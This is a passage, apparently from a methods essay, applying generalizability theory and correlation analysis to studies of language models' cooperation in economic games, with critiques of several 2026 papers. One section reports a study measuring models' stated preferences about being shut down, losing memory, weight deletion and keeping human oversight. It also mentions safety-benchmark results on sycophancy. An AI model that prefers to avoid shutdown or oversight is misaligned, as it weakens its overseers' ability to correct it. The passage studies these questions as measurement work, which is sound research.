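Treating the games as fixed has a similar effect. If the buyer cares only about those four games, the differences in how models react to them count as signal, and the coefficient for four games and five wordings rises from 0.63 to 0.87 with no new runs. In an example from NCME's slides, a writing test's coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when the prompts are treated as fixed. A published coefficient for cooperation means little unless the researcher states which facets were random.

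A template that suits a dictator game may read oddly in a trust game, so a researcher may prefer to write separate wordings for each game. The wordings are then nested within the games, and the 20 prompts contain 20 independent wordings instead of five. The error falls to 0.030 / 4 + (0.010 + 0.040) / 20 = 0.010, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. In the G study, however, nesting merges the model-by-wording component with the residual, so a researcher who doesn't yet know the components should cross the facets first and nest later.

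For absolute decisions, the error also includes the main effects of game and wording and their interaction. If these variances are 0.040, 0.004 and 0.010, they add 0.0113 to the error variance of the design with four games and five wordings, and the index of dependability is 0.47. The total error variance is then 0.0228, so a model's measured rate typically differs from its universe score by about 15 percentage points. A measured rate of 70% would be compatible with a universe score anywhere from about 40 to 100%.

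That last calculation also works for a buyer with only one candidate model, who has no variance between models and so no coefficient to compute. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to models that label or grade text, treating the model as fixed and projecting the standard error of an average score for any number of items, prompt variants and repeats. The paper recommends a small pilot that covers the factors that vary in actual use. It also cautions that the projection depends on which prompts went into the pilot, and is therefore a diagnosis and not a rule to apply mechanically.

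### An application to stated preferences

The closest full application to language models concerns their stated preferences. Earlier studies of these preferences disagreed, but they had differed in models, questions and methods all at once. To find out why they disagreed, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested eight models on the same 15 outcomes with five instruments, five times each. The outcomes included being shut down, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation.

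An instrument here is a format for eliciting a preference, so switching instruments is a bigger change than rewording a prompt. In the first, the model chose between two described states. In the second and third, it was offered points with a rising penalty, stated in numbers in one and in words in the other, and the researchers recorded where it stopped. In the fourth, it gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted a choice it was about to make.

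The five instruments use different scales, so Hung standardized each model's scores on each instrument. This gives every model the same average, so the model component is zero by construction. The analysis measures a model's profile, meaning which outcomes it prefers to others. The model-by-outcome component is the part of the profile that stays the same across instruments, and the three-way interaction is the part that changes with the instrument.

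| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual, across repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The share of model-specific variance that depended on the instrument was 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%. Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the instruments had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in those simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

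With five instruments and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient of a profile is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 / 5 + 0.3279 / 25) = 0.348

The coefficient is 0.051 with one instrument and one repeat. Hung projects that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, and the variance components give the same figure. At 0.80, the error must be a quarter of the signal, or 0.0070. With five repeats, each instrument contributes an error of 0.1963 + 0.3279 / 5 = 0.2619, and dividing this by 0.0070 gives 37.5. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

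The 38 instruments would have to be as different from one another as the five were, and some of the five were nearly duplicates. Choosing between two states and predicting that choice gave outcome rankings that correlated at 0.99, and the two instruments with rising costs correlated at 0.86. The choice between states correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with the rising-cost instruments. Hung suspects the negative value reflects a real disagreement but can't rule out that one instrument's scale was reversed.

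Hung also analysed each outcome separately, as one might analyse a single game. The coefficients ranged from zero for four outcomes, including weight deletion, to 0.894 for keeping human oversight. An average over many questions can therefore hide a few that reliably distinguish the models. The 0.894 is probably too high, though, because it is the highest of 15 estimates from so few models.

This is one paper by one researcher, from a research sprint in August 2026, and its main results rest on five models because Hung dropped three that gave unusable answers. It is relevant to cooperation studies mostly for its method. Preferences over shutdown may be far less settled than choices in a prisoner's dilemma, so the 87.6% doesn't carry over. The standardization shouldn't carry over either, because setting each model's average to zero would erase the differences in cooperativeness that a researcher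 wants to find. If the games have different scales, the researcher can standardize the scores within each game, across models, which preserves those differences.

### Too few models

The same method produced a much less certain result for safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps such as splitting a task among several copies. The study scored 60,112 responses, but the sample in a generalizability analysis is the set of models, not the responses, and only five models had a full set of scores.

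The generalizability coefficient for a model's overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be worthless for ranking models or quite good at it. Reasonable changes to the analysis also moved the estimate, to 0.58 without the benchmark on sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

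Gringras's results also show that a small main effect doesn't rule out an interaction. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in responses, but under one scaffold Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 percentage points on the sycophancy benchmark while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Averaging over models hid these opposite changes. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest source of random variation, at about 59%. A decision study with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds gave a reliability coefficient of only 0.51.

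Shavelson and Webb give a formula that explains the wide interval:

variance of an estimated component = (2 / c²) × the sum of (expected mean square² / degrees of freedom)

The sum covers all the mean squares that enter the estimate, and c is the number by which the researcher divides to get the component. In the invented design with four games and five wordings, the model component of 0.020 comes from four mean squares:

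model = (models − model by game − model by wording + residual) / 20

The mean square for models has an expected value of 0.63, and with five models it has only 4 degrees of freedom. It contributes 0.63² / 4, or 0.099, to the sum, while the other three terms together contribute about 0.003. The standard error of the model component is then 0.023, which is larger than the component itself. It falls to 0.015 with ten models and about 0.006 with fifty. With five models, even an unlimited number of games and wordings would leave a standard error of 0.014.

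Resampling doesn't solve the problem. Gringras obtained the interval by drawing five models at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. Fewer than 4% of such samples contain all five models, and most contain three or four.

Hung's figure of 38 instruments depends on the model-by-outcome component of 0.0279, which has a standard error of about 0.016. By the same formula, 24 instruments would be enough if the component were one standard error higher, and 88 would be needed if it were one standard error lower. One instrument is far too few in either case, but 38 is only a rough estimate.

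Small studies are better at estimating the sources of error than the variance among models. In the invented design with five models, the model-by-game component is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.016. This estimate is relatively precise because the interaction has 12 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for models. A researcher with five models can therefore judge roughly whether to add more games or more wordings, but should not publish the coefficient without its interval.

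The theory also assumes that the models are a random sample from some population, but successive versions from one company are not. Hung concedes that the eight models were a convenience sample.

### Negative estimates

The researcher calculates the components by subtraction, so an estimate can be negative, as it can for the intraclass correlation. In the table of four models and three games, the model component would have been negative if the mean square for models had been smaller than the residual mean square.

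Two common causes of a negative estimate for the model component are chance, especially with few models, and a statistical model that doesn't fit the data. The model component is an average covariance between games, so it can be negative if the models that share most in the dictator game tend to contribute least in the public goods game. A study with two or three games could easily include such a pair, so the researcher should check the covariance for each pair of games before attributing a negative estimate to chance.

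Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate of a variance component with zero and using that zero in any other calculation that includes the component. Hung does this for the four outcomes with a coefficient of zero, labels them, and notes that they show a failure to separate the models from noise, not agreement among the models. Intervals that begin at exactly zero, like those in Gringras's study, are typical of this practice. Shavelson and Webb point out that the replacement biases the estimates. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which rules out negative variances and gives a range of plausible values instead of a single zero.

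### Refusals and missing answers

The mean-square method requires a score in every cell of the design, but models sometimes refuse to play or answer in a form the program can't read. A few missing scores can force researchers to discard a lot of data. In Hung's study, 158 of 3,000 cells (about 5%) had no score. The largest complete set that kept every instrument and outcome contained five of the eight models, so using it meant discarding 37.5% of the cells.

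The gaps were also concentrated in particular models and questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero on every scored exchange-rate question. The Hermes model hit the answer-length limit in 32.4% of its responses. The remaining five models answered readily, so their variance may differ from that of models in general. Refusals also varied by instrument, and the exchange-rate question produced the fewest usable answers.

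Gringras's missing cell was Gemini 3 Pro's score on the sycophancy benchmark. Dropping Gemini 3 Pro removed the model with the highest overall safety rate, though that rate came from only three benchmarks. Restricted maximum likelihood, the fitting method behind lmer, can use incomplete tables, and it produced the coefficient of 0.37. It assumes that the missing score would have been close to what the rest of the table predicts, which is doubtful when the score is missing because the model declined to answer.

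Refusals can also distort measures of stability. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models survey questions about values and measured how much the answers varied between runs and between wordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused two questions under every wording. Recording each refusal as the same value would have produced zero variance and made the model look perfectly stable, so Nguyen and Ahmad marked the variance as undefined. As a result, they could not place two of the twelve models on their map of cultural values.

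A refusal is neither cooperation nor defection. Counting refusals as defections makes cautious models look selfish, and discarding them means comparing models on different sets of prompts. The safest course is to report refusal rates for each model and game, then estimate the variance components twice, once on the part of the table with no missing cells and once with a method that allows missing data. If the two sets of estimates disagree, the conclusion depends on how the refusals are handled.

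### What the existing game studies lack

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a generalizability study of language models' cooperation in games. A study can also be called a generalizability study without separating the sources of variance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which measures how consistently models recommend brands, gives a formula with separate terms for prompts, models and repeats. But its reported variance components come from a simpler analysis whose only random effect is the combination of model and prompt, so it can't separate the variance due to models from the variance due to prompts.

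Most cooperation studies have a similar gap, which NCME's slides call "the problem of one". If a study includes only one condition of a facet, such as a single game, it can't separate that facet's effect from other effects. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports 108 sessions with three models. The sessions differed in, among other things, whether the players' behaviour was public and whether they knew when the game would end, but all of them used a public goods game. Any difference between the models could therefore reflect a general tendency to cooperate or a reaction to that game, and no analysis of those data can show which.

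Using several games solves this only if the scores are comparable. *The Memory Curse* (2026) scores each of its four games by cooperation rate. In its traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 5, the highest allowed, counts as cooperation, so a model that always claims 4 scores zero, like one that always claims 2. Part of the model-by-game component would then come from the choice of cutoff. Using the average claim as the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would avoid this.

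CoopEval also has four games, but in the unmodified versions nearly all the variance between its six subjects would come from GPT-4o, because the other five almost always defected. Dong and colleagues may have the best existing data for dividing the variance, since they used many wordings of seven games. But only four models played all seven, which leaves three degrees of freedom for the differences between models.

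A study with 30 models, ten one-shot games, eight wordings and five runs would need 12,000 plays. Hung's 11,528 requests took 102 minutes. Running the test would take much less time than finding 30 models that aren't near-copies of one another and writing ten games whose scores mean the same thing.

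## Comparing scores across games

A generalizability coefficient summarizes how consistent scores are across a set of games in one number, so it can't show which games' scores are correlated. Suppose models that contribute a lot in the public goods game also give a lot in the dictator game, but neither score is related to scores in the trust game. The coefficient might be moderate, and a researcher could report a fairly reliable measure of cooperativeness even though the first two games reflect one tendency and the trust game reflects another. A table of correlations between games would show this pattern.

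### Building the table

The researcher averages each model's scores in each game over the same wordings and opponents, then correlates these averages across models for every pair of games. The correlation table should also include games meant to measure a different trait, because two scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to cooperativeness.

This invented example covers 20 models. The public goods and dictator games measure cooperativeness, and the demand game and chicken measure aggressiveness. In the demand game, two players each claim part of a sum and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the sum. In chicken, two players drive towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Reliabilities are in parentheses, with observed correlations below them and correlations corrected for unreliability above.

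| | Public goods | Dictator | Demand | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share contributed | (0.90) | 0.53 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Dictator: share given away | 0.45 | (0.80) | −0.53 | −0.08 |
| Demand: share claimed | −0.15 | −0.40 | (0.70) | 0.34 |
| Chicken: rate of going straight | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.20 | (0.50) |

The correction reverses the rule that noise shrinks correlations:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of game A × reliability of game B)

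After correction, the two cooperation games correlate at 0.53 and the two aggression games at 0.34. If cooperativeness and aggressiveness were separate traits, both figures should be clearly larger than any correlation between a cooperation game and an aggression game, ignoring the sign. But the dictator and demand games, one from each pair, correlate at −0.53. Both ask the model to divide a sum of money, so a habit of splitting sums equally would explain this correlation even if the model had neither trait. Psychologists call this kind of table a multitrait-multimethod matrix and use it to separate the effect of the trait being measured from the effect of the test format.

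Some language models choose large numbers whether or not doing so is cooperative. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), openly downloadable models chose numbers from 0 to 10 in several games. Some small models took 9.5 to 10 units from a shared pool, which is selfish. They also chose an effort of 9.9 to 10 in a game that rewards joint effort, which is cooperative, and put 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round into a fund that needed about one, which is wasteful. A preference for large numbers explains all three results. It would also create a correlation between any two games in which a large number counts as cooperation. Researchers can guard against this by including games in which the cooperative answer is a small number.

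Correcting a correlation between two games for unreliability requires a reliability estimate that covers the circumstances that differ between the games, so a retest with identical text isn't enough. The correction also doesn't make the estimated correlation more precise. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.74, and dividing by 0.85 to correct it changes the interval to 0.01 to 0.88. If nearly all models score the same in a game, the reliability of its scores is near zero and the corrected correlation can be almost anything, even above 1.

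### Models from one developer

Two versions of Claude share a developer, much of their training data and probably many training methods. If they score alike, the second adds little evidence that two games measure the same trait. A table with 25 models from a few developers therefore contains fewer than 25 independent observations. If each developer supplies m models, the number of independent models that would be as informative about a zero correlation is roughly

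number of models / (1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between models from the same developer in each of the two games. With 25 models from five developers and r₁ = r₂ = 0.7, the result is about 8. Two unrelated games could then easily show a correlation as large as 0.69 by chance, compared with 0.40 for 25 independent models.

Researchers can check whether shared developers explain a correlation between two games by recalculating it with one developer left out at a time. They can also subtract each developer's average in each game from its models' scores and correlate the differences. If the correlation remains, models that cooperate more than others from the same developer in one game also tend to do so in the other, which a shared developer can't explain.

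### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* comes close to providing the data such a table needs. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games in eight categories, from auctions to trust games. The ten cooperation games are four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

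Affonso ran the models in two groups. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials planned for each combination of game and opponent. Nine larger, more expensive models played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. These are the average cooperation rates for the three largest developers:

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
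|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; with thinking: 39.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

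The other five models scored between 19.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 49.4% (Qwen 3.5 Flash).

Scores in the competitive and coordination games were much closer together. Players matched their choices in 62 to 85% of coordination rounds. A competitiveness index ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and an index of strategic depth, which measures how many steps ahead a player reasons, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso concludes that models share an ability to reason strategically, probably learned from similar texts, while each developer's later training determines how cooperative they are.

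A simpler explanation for the narrow range of the coordination scores could be that one of the six games in that category is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Good players match half the time whatever their disposition, which pulls every model towards the same average. The narrow range also limits how strongly these scores can correlate with other measures.

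### Opponents and model size

The 48-fold difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is the paper's headline result, but the two models faced different partners. Cooperative models usually return cooperation, so they look more cooperative when their partners cooperate more. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's partners in 50%.

The published conditional rates allow a rough adjustment for differences between the models' partners. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected, compared with 68.5% and 5.1% for Haiku 4.5. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 32 percentage points more often than Haiku. The gap would have been about 12 points if both had faced partners that cooperated half the time, and about 17 if both had faced Opus's friendlier partners. The adjustment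 is rough because a player's own moves affect how a partner such as tit-for-tat behaves. Around half of the apparent difference between Anthropic's large and small models may come from the opponents.

A model's average cooperation score also depends on the mix of games. Affonso used 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemmas and usually three in the other cooperation games. Under this design, roughly three quarters of a larger model's cooperation trials were prisoner's dilemmas, so its average mostly describes one kind of game. With one trial per combination, we also can't separate a model's reaction to a game from chance. Running four more trials of each of Opus 4.6's 449 combinations would have cost about $275 at the paper's average price per trial.

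The smaller models were all meant to play the same set of games, but their number of cooperation trials ranged from 262 to 616, so some of the difference between their averages may come from missing games.

Affonso planned versions with other stories, goals and personalities but didn't run them at scale, so the 71.5% for Opus 4.6 applies to one style of prompt. It might not hold for others, since a single goal sentence can stop a model cooperating, as in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

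### Developers and generations

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning and generation, but the supporting table lists only averages and ranges for each developer. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the published cooperation rates of the 25 models. If the models were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, the groups would account for 25% on average.

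Almost all of the developer effect comes from the larger models. Among the nine larger models, the developer accounts for about 69% of the variance, mainly because the four Claude models are within 2.5 points of one another. Among the eleven smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 13%, less than randomly assigned developer labels would on average. The best-supported claim is that four closely related Claude models cooperated more with fixed strategies than five large models from OpenAI and Google did.

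The drift between generations is clearer among the smaller models because they were all in the same part of the experiment. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. These changes are much larger than the sampling error.

The larger models don't continue either trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but the cooperation rate recovered to 48.4% with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer therefore can't predict how cooperative a developer's next model will be from the last two.

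Affonso also overstates one drop in cooperation. He warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see its model defect 33 times as often. But 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated about one eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini, and it defected 94% of the time, less than double GPT-4o Mini's rate of about 50%.

### Endgame and reciprocity types

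Affonso also sorted models by their behavior near the end of a ten-round game, when the prompt states the number of rounds. Each entry is the cooperation rate in that round, over all ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
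| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

A "terminal cooperator" cooperates in more than half of final rounds, a "strategic exploiter" has a cooperation rate above 50% in round 9 and below 10% in round 10, and an "unconditional defector" stays below 20% throughout. Three of the nine models in the table fit none of these definitions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stop cooperating at the end, as Gemini 3 Pro does, but their round 9 rates are too low for them to count as strategic exploiters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the categories.

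The two patterns at the end are still real and useful. A supplier could safely expect Gemini 3 Pro to defect in the last round of a contract under this prompt, even though its overall cooperation rate is close to that of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o Mini. In the studies Affonso cites, people cooperate in about 10 to 20% of final rounds.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but simple reciprocity could produce the same numbers. If partners cooperated in about 60% of ninth rounds, a model that followed Opus 4.6's usual conditional rates and ignored the round number would cooperate in about 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso concedes that the models may not tend to reason backwards from the last round. A one-shot game would help separate these explanations, since a model that values cooperation for its own sake should cooperate there too. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier version,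 defected in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' one-shot trials. This is evidence against Affonso's suggestion, although their prompt was different.

A further classification uses the two conditional cooperation rates. Examples of its types are:

- Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, return cooperation and rarely forgive defection.
- Grudge-holders, such as Gemini 3 Flash (83.6% after cooperation, 0.3% after defection), return cooperation and almost never forgive.
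- Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano (2.1% and 1.0%), defect whatever the partner does.
- Anti-reciprocators cooperate more after defection than after cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one, with 14.3% after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.

The data can't reliably separate strict reciprocators from grudge-holders. A grudge-holder forgives less than 3% of defections. Gemini 3 Pro forgave 2.8% (5 of 181), so forgiving one more would have changed its type. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5%, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

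The prompt may have caused Llama's odd pattern. A model of the same name showed ordinary reciprocity in Pal and colleagues' experiments, and the reshuffled letters in Affonso's prompts may have confused a weaker model. If so, its answers would be weak evidence of how it treats its partners.

### One cooperative trait?

Affonso tested models in enough games to check for a single cooperative trait but doesn't publish correlations between the games. The closest substitute is a principal component analysis, which summarizes the differences between models using a few weighted combinations of their scores. The first combination accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. If each of the 38 games supplied all five scores, the data would have 190 columns. Random numbers in those columns for 25 models would give a first combination that accounts for only about 8% of the variance, so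 the models differ in some way that affects their scores in many games.

It isn't clear that this is a difference in cooperativeness. The five scores for each game are how random the choices were, how consistent they were, the rate in the first round, the change at the end and the share of the most common choice. A model that keeps making the same choice would stand out on several of these scores in every game, whether it cooperates or defects. The paper's figure labels the first combination "overall behavioural intensity", but the caption treats the two combinations as prosociality and strategic competence.

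The trust games are a more direct check, and Affonso describes their results as parallel to cooperation. This holds at the extremes, with a trust index of 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. But Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only 19.9% of cases and had a trust index of 0.59, higher than the Claude average of 0.57. Across the seven developers' averages, cooperation and trust correlate at 0.09. Without Meta, whose only model here is Llama, the correlation is 0.79. Seven points are too few to choose between these figures, but the difference shows how much a conclusion about a general trait can depend on one model.

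### Aggression and fairness

A model that rarely cooperates isn't necessarily aggressive. Affonso claims that cooperation and aggressiveness in bargaining are independent, because a model that cooperates 70% of the time doesn't demand less in bargaining than other models. His evidence is that models demanded 32 to 51% of the total when they played one another. But the models that cooperated around 70% of the time weren't in those games, because they played only against fixed strategies.

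The paper's other results suggest that low demands, generous offers and cooperation may go together, at least across Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Claude models demanded 32 to 41% in the demand game and offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game. OpenAI's newest models, which cooperated least in the smaller group, demanded more and offered less. The sixteen smaller models could supply a fairer test because they all played one another. But even a correlation of exactly zero among them would have an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so it couldn't establish independence.

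The game of Chicken adds almost nothing to this comparison because 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, so there is hardly any difference between them to correlate with cooperation.

The evidence is better for retaliation, which is closer to the human tendency to punish. Across Affonso's 25 models, cooperation after the partner cooperates and cooperation after the partner defects correlate at −0.18, with an interval from about −0.53 to 0.24. A model's readiness to return cooperation is therefore a weak predictor of how readily it forgives. Cooperation and punishment are similarly separate in people, but the people in those studies paid to punish, whereas defecting after a defection doesn't lower a player's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. The two groups of models also faced different opponents, which affects the correlation.

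Fair offers in the ultimatum game can come from a preference for fairness, an attempt to avoid rejection, or a habit of splitting equally, so they don't measure fairness alone. Researchers could separate fairness from cooperativeness by adding games in which the fair choice lowers the players' total payoff, such as games where a player can reject an unequal but profitable division.

### Predicting teamwork from games

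If games measure a lasting tendency, their scores should predict behaviour outside games. Kumar and colleagues tested this with teams of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools. Four teams in turn analysed a synthetic dataset, built a model of it, evaluated the model and wrote a scientific report. The teams shared one budget of 0.50 to 10 dollars for their work. GPT-5.4 mini then graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, and Kumar and colleagues rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

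The same models played six games, usually in two groups of five:

- Weakest link: each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own.
- Common pool: players take up to 10 units each from a pool of 100. The remainder triples and is shared equally.
- Common pool with sanctions: the same game, but players can pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group.
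- Collective risk: players pay into a fund over ten rounds and may lose their savings if it falls short of 100.
- O-ring: players withdraw units from a pool, at a cost to themselves, to do their share of a job that fails if anyone's share is too small.
- Public goods: players divide 10 tokens between themselves, their group and everyone.

Kumar and colleagues used regression to predict the grades from the six game scores. They controlled for model size, whether the model reasons before answering, and its results on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. They also controlled for the task, the budget and how much the agents knew about spending.

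The main analysis covers 34 of the 35 models described in the abstract. The appendix repeats it with 41 models, more than twice as many conditions, and an added control for mathematical ability. Each entry shows the change in the grade for a one-standard-deviation increase in the game score, first with 34 models and then with 41. An asterisk means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
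|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | 0.048 → 0.019 | 0.091 → −0.039 | 0.150 → −0.096 |
| Common pool: units taken | −0.022* → −0.065 | 0.827 → 0.651 | 0.748 → 0.043* |
| Common pool with sanctions: units taken | −0.006* → 0.020 | −0.632 → −0.520 | −0.578 → 0.311 |
| Collective risk: contribution | 0.000* → 0.002 | 0.012 → 0.013 | −0.004* → −0.023 |
| O-ring: units withdrawn | −0.008 → −0.023 | −0.146 → −0.162 | −0.216 → −0.232 |
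| Public goods: group contribution | −0.041 → −0.052 | 0.321 → 0.151 | 0.001* → −0.268 |

One of the paper's main conclusions is that effort in the weakest-link game is associated with better reports on all three measures, but in the larger analysis the effect on quality and completeness is negative. The intervals for completeness, 0.079 to 0.218 in the first analysis and −0.146 to −0.045 in the larger one, don't overlap, although the analyses share most of their models.

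The intervals are too narrow because the regression treats each experimental condition as a separate observation. A model has the same game scores in every condition, so the evidence for these effects depends on the number of models. The analysis has 41 models and eleven predictors that differ only between models. The regression also has no term for lasting differences between models beyond those predictors. Adding conditions for the same models therefore shrinks the intervals without adding much evidence.

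The large effects for the two common-pool games come from putting two similar scores into one regression. In the larger analysis, a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games has a predicted quality 0.13 higher (0.651 − 0.520). Kumar and colleagues read the opposite signs as evidence that a model's sensitivity to sanctions matters more than its greed. That may be true, but regressions often give large opposite effects to two scores that measure nearly the same thing.

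Only the O-ring score has the same sign for all three measures in both analyses, but its meaning is unclear. In this game, a player who withdraws nothing contributes nothing and makes the team fail, while the best result requires everyone to withdraw 6 units. Withdrawing more is therefore the cooperative choice up to 6 units, after which the extra units mostly waste the player's own money. The paper nonetheless interprets the result as a sign that greedy or disengaged models make poor team members.

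Kumar and colleagues' original regression allowed the reports to influence the estimated game scores. To check whether this had happened, they also estimated the scores first and the effects afterwards. The effects kept the same signs, but some shrank considerably. For example, the common-pool effect on quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418.

Results across games show little sign of a general tendency to cooperate. Kumar and colleagues found that 64% of results in the weakest-link game came close to the best one for the group, compared with fewer than 1% in the common pool game. The game affected this far more than the model's family did. They conclude that the models have no uniform pro-social bias. Their data would allow a full table of correlations between the six games across 41 models, but the paper doesn't include one.

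### Word associations, questionnaires and choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared three ways of measuring altruism in 24 models from nine developers. One was an adapted Implicit Association Test, in which models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest or other-interest. The original test measures people's reaction times, which models don't have in the same sense, so this version mostly checks whether a model knows what the words mean. The average score was 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 42% of models scored above 0.9.

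The second measure was a questionnaire of 15 statements about helping, rated from 1 to 7. The third was a set of 17 situations in which the model advised a friend to take a selfish or a generous option, such as keeping 100 dollars or donating all of it. A pilot study also included a balanced option, but every model chose it every time, so Andric removed it. Models recommended the generous option 65.6% of the time on average, from 47.9% (Mistral Nemo) to 85.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

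| Pair of measures | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word associations and questionnaire | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Questionnaire and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but Andric rightly cautions that the study couldn't reliably detect correlations below about 0.5. Single models also affect the results considerably. Leaving out GPT-OSS-120B lowers the correlation between questionnaire and choices to 0.24, and leaving out Llama 3.1 8B raises it to 0.41. In an earlier pilot with eight models, word associations and choices correlated at −0.63, compared with 0.22 in the full study.

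The choices are also noisy. If each model's roughly 50 answers were independent, chance alone would spread the scores by about 7 percentage points, compared with the observed 8.8. That implies a reliability of about 0.4, and correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.36 to about 0.56. Repeated answers probably varied less than this calculation assumes, because Andric used a low temperature. In that case, each score depends on 17 situations, some of which are poor tests of altruism. For example, advising a friend to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger may be good safety advice.

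Andric's most prominent finding is that models overestimate their own altruism, based on average scores of 77.5% on the questionnaire and 65.6% for their choices. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is an average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and the second depends on how much the friend has to give up in each situation. Less demanding favours would have closed the gap without any change in the models. The correlation between the measures doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which models score higher than others.

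Developers differed little in Andric's study (p = 0.73). The three Claude models ranged from 60.4 to 85.4%, with none of the tight clustering that Affonso found. Five models appear under the same names in both studies:

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's ten games | Generous choices in Andric's situations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 72.9% |
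| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 72.9% |

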